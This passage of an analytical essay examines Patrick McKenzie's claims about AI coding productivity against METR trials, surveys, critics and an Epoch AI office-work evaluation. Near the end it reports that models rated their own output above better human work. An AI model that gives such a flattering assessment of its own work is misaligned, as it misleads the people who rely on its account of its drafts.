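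McKenzie also argued that an old disappointment with the tools is weak evidence against them, because they get much better every three to six months. In his view, anyone who saw no benefit in June 2025 should check again in October. He thought engineers might as well start practicing anyway, since the skill would be useful once the models were good enough. Tzfati agreed about the improvement but saw less urgency, because better models would also be easier to learn to use, so people who started later would not be at a disadvantage.

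In January 2026, after the payments session, McKenzie said large companies lose billions of dollars a year to failed payments because nobody can spare a few days of engineering and the meetings that go with it. He thinks many problems are like this, and that people would be much better off if "a relatively small amount of cognition" stopped being scarce. He expected other kinds of office work to change as coding had, though perhaps not all of them and perhaps not right away.

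McKenzie's largest claim is that, in the pessimistic case, models turn out "only as impactful on human society as the Internet was". He considers the Internet the most important thing humanity has ever accomplished. His claim about models does not follow from the rest of his argument, since a tool could save office workers many hours a week and still matter much less than the Internet. It is also hard to test, because he gave no date or measure for it.

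### The engineers he trusts, and a critic

McKenzie relies heavily on other people's judgment. In January 2026 he cited Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who called the switch to agents the biggest change to his basic way of coding in about two decades. He cites Thomas Ptacek, his Starfighter co-founder, most often. In both June 2025 and January 2026, he quoted Ptacek as saying that, even if progress stopped, models would still be the second most important development of his career.

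The line comes from Ptacek's essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which makes a narrower case than McKenzie does. Ptacek limits his case to software and says he is inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing. He thinks hallucination is more or less a solved problem in programming, because an agent that invents a function gets an error when it compiles or tests the code, and tries again. Nothing similar happens when a model invents a fact in a market report. Ptacek still reads the code line by line and edits almost all of it. He also thought AI was getting about the right amount of attention, which he put at the level of smartphones in 2008 and below that of the Internet. The essay is good evidence for McKenzie's claims about programming, but it does not support his extension of them to other office work or his comparison of AI with the Internet.

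McKenzie has himself given reasons to expect language models to do better at programming than at other work. Programmers have published huge amounts of code for models to learn from, and an agent that goes wrong can discard its work and restart from a known good state, which he doubted would be as easy with an appeal to the Supreme Court.

Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a software consultant's blog post, replies to Ptacek and does not mention McKenzie, but some of it applies to McKenzie too. Ptacek had dismissed people whose experience with models was more than six months old. The consultant asked why enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same six months earlier, when the tools were by their own account much worse. This objection seems right to me, because if models improve quickly, old praise is as out of date as old disappointment. But the objection does not show that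 the current praise is wrong.

The consultant also objected to Ptacek's citing an unnamed friend who said colleagues without AI seemed to be standing still. Ptacek had vouched for the friend's honesty, but honest people can be wrong about their own productivity. The consultant had spoken to more than 150 professionals in about a year, and said that when any of them made him feel slow, AI was never the reason. This is also testimony, and is no better controlled than Ptacek's. The consultant conceded that models help with a fair number of tedious problems, and asked why no one would simply demonstrate the rest. McKenzie's annotated payments session is a reasonable answer to that request, though it cannot show how long the same work would have taken without a model.

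### The METR trial

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, had measured this directly. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers submitted 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

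A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They were experts who had recorded their times as they worked, and they still mistook a slowdown for a speedup. This is a serious problem for McKenzie's argument, because most of his evidence in mid-2025 was skilled engineers' own reports of how much faster they were.

The trial does not show that models were useless, even then. Developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Their projects, which included the Haskell compiler, were large and old, with high standards for new code. Developers often had to clean up or rewrite what the model produced. Using the tools was optional, and developers chose to use them on about 84% of the tasks where they could, even though the tools slowed them down.

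In August 2025, McKenzie discussed the result with Joel Becker, one of the researchers, in the Complex Systems episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. He praised the trial for using commercially valuable work and said developers lose track of time when they are absorbed in a problem. His main response was that new projects differ from work on existing systems, which the trial studied and which makes up most programming. He was building his conference game that month and found the speed-up "unreal", at least subjectively. He had expected one task to take eight hours, and his timestamps showed it had taken 37 minutes. He acknowledged that this was an anecdote, not a randomized trial, and Becker joked that he now had some reason to doubt McKenzie's self-reports.

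The timestamps show that the task took 37 minutes, but the eight hours was McKenzie's estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI so that it could measure how long work takes without it. Still, eight hours is 13 times 37 minutes, while the developers in METR's trial misjudged their time by a factor of about 1.5. McKenzie's estimate would have to be much further off than theirs for him to have saved no time. I think he probably did save a lot of time on that task, but it is only one task, and he presumably mentioned it because it was striking.

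He also pointed out that the tools were very new and said nobody had more than six months' experience with agents, a figure he corrected to nine months in a note. Becker had expected a speed-up too, so he and his colleagues watched many hours of recordings to see if something had gone wrong. Becker did not see ways the developers could have used the tools enormously better. When McKenzie suggested that models might soon learn to match a project's house style, Becker replied that "style" includes whether the parts of a program fit together properly, and that he would want to measure it.

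### Later measurements

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results suggest a modest gain but don't rule out a small loss.

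METR does not take them at face value. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Becker told the podcast Latent Space that developers now also often work on several tasks at once, so it is hard to say how long any one of them took.

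METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than these figures, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier. That is plausible, but the refusals alone are weak evidence for it, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them.

A survey of 349 technical workers that METR ran between February and April 2026 is relevant to McKenzie's argument about neglected work. METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed their speed and how much it had changed the value of what they produced. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR had expected a gap like this. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

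The same will be true of many tasks that people have put off for years. They put them off partly because the tasks were not very important, so doing them 20 times faster does not make anyone 20 times more productive. McKenzie's failed payments were a better case than most because he knew they were costing him money. Even the lower figures in the survey may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

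The evidence for rapid improvement is stronger. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This supports McKenzie's advice to keep checking back, but the pilot did not measure how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

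METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

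The measured slowdown comes from one demanding setting in early 2025, and most of METR's findings since then point toward gains. I would not put much weight on any particular estimate of the size of those gains.

### Why he expects slow effects

McKenzie is more cautious about timing than his rhetoric suggests. He told Tzfati that he discounts the forecasts of many people in AI safety because, in some areas, change can happen only as quickly as existing institutions accept the technology. His example was checking whether someone is wealthy enough to invest in a startup under US rules. A computer can easily add two numbers and compare the total with a threshold, but investors want a lawyer or an accountant to certify the answer. McKenzie has paid for this service more than five times.

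He applied the same reasoning to software. In August 2025 he guessed that companies would take 36 to 72 months to adapt to a world with vastly more code, after which engineers might review only samples of what models write. In January 2026 he expected coding tools to relieve some of the shortage of engineering time in large organizations, but would not bet that they would relieve all of it.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that fits this view fairly well. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases than developers who did not. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the work people still do after the code is written.

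They also found something that supports McKenzie's argument less. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Slow approval inside companies can't explain this, because these apps had already been released. Some may need longer to find users, but many of the extra apps may not have been worth much to anyone.

Slow adoption also makes McKenzie's position harder to refute. If models have little visible effect on the economy, he can blame institutions, while a skeptic can blame the models. Studies of individuals are more useful for distinguishing between these explanations. The developers METR studied didn't need a committee's approval to use their tools, so institutional caution does not explain the 2025 slowdown, although the strict standards of their projects probably contributed.

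### What happens when writing is cheap

In the June 2026 conversation with Clara Collier, McKenzie predicted that companies will produce many more memos. He expects models to do much of the writing, and also to read the memos and flag the ones that deserve a person's attention. He compared this with email, which let people write far more than they could when a memo needed a typist. He thinks the best few percent of emails at a well-run company are as rigorous as the classic memos. Even if he is right, that is a small share, and most people would not call the growth of email a pure gain in productivity.

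Language models can do more damage where an institution relied on writing taking effort. McKenzie discussed this later in 2026 with Max Spero, who runs Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, in Complex Systems' *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram’s Max Spero*. McKenzie said that unemployment offices have a roughly fixed staff to read claims, and that the people who set the staffing assume claims can't rise 200-fold in a year, which could happen if models write them.

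Having a model read the applications would not solve this. McKenzie estimated that reading is perhaps 5% of the work of approving a grant. Most of the rest is a committee comparing applications for the same money. If reading took no work and applications rose 200-fold, the committee would still have 200 times as many to compare, unless it found another way to turn people down.

McKenzie says credit bureaus may discard a dispute letter copied from a template but must investigate one that shows individual effort. Models can write individually worded bank letters in his style for almost nothing, so individual wording is no longer a reliable sign of effort. McKenzie is glad that people who struggle to write such letters can now get help. But the letters also create work for whoever receives them, which a study of the time senders saved would not count. These examples are good evidence that models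 will matter to institutions, but weaker evidence that they will make those institutions work better.

### Whether engineers will keep their jobs

McKenzie expects demand for software engineers to hold up or grow. He likes to say that the first AI meant to put programmers out of work was the compiler, a program that translates readable code into instructions for a machine. Compilers made programmers far more productive, and the world came to employ many more of them. He also says that big technology companies list possible projects every quarter and can staff very few of them. If engineers became 100 times more effective, he told Tzfati, companies would take on more of those projects rather than employ a hundredth as many people.

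If each project needs a hundredth of the labor, a company has to fund 100 times as many projects of similar size to keep the same number of engineers. The lists show that plenty of ideas exist, but not that enough of them are worth even a much lower price. The flat app downloads are a small reason to doubt that enough are.

Tzfati liked the idea of the list but had a different objection, that people would no longer be doing the same job. Some would act like product managers, deciding what to build, and others would audit code that nobody trusted a model to get right. If people came to trust the models, the auditors would not be needed either, though he was unsure that would ever happen. He expected AI to do a very large share of application development by itself within about a year and a half, or by the end of 2026.

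McKenzie had expected a slower change, but by the Pangram conversation he had moved a long way toward Tzfati's view of the code itself. He agreed with Spero that writing code line by line, once the core of the profession, had been "completely automated in the last 18 months". Even so, he said he would advise a student to major in computer science, because someone has to understand how systems fit together and find out what a business needs. Spero said that senior engineers were earning more than ever, but that the market for new graduates was not doing as well. If Spero is right about new graduates, that counts somewhat against McKenzie's reassurances in 2025 to people at the start of their careers.

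The compiler comparison works as long as models take over one part of the job and leave the rest to people. With compilers, people still had to ask customers what the software was for. Models can already do some of that work, so I find the history less reassuring than McKenzie does.

### Models on real office work in late 2026

The most direct recent test of whether models can do a whole office job is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results against what Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Becker had told McKenzie in 2025 that benchmark scores might not match practical usefulness in this way.

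Slow adoption can't explain these results, because Epoch gave the models the work directly. The results are evidence against the view that current models can replace a skilled analyst. McKenzie has not claimed that, and the results do little to weaken his main claim. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center, and a draft that gets most of the way to a professional standard can be worth a lot to someone able to finish it.

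The details are more worrying for people who want to use models as he does. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings, just as a model had missed the line about travel costs that McKenzie considered a jackpot. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about asking a model whether its draft is good enough to send.
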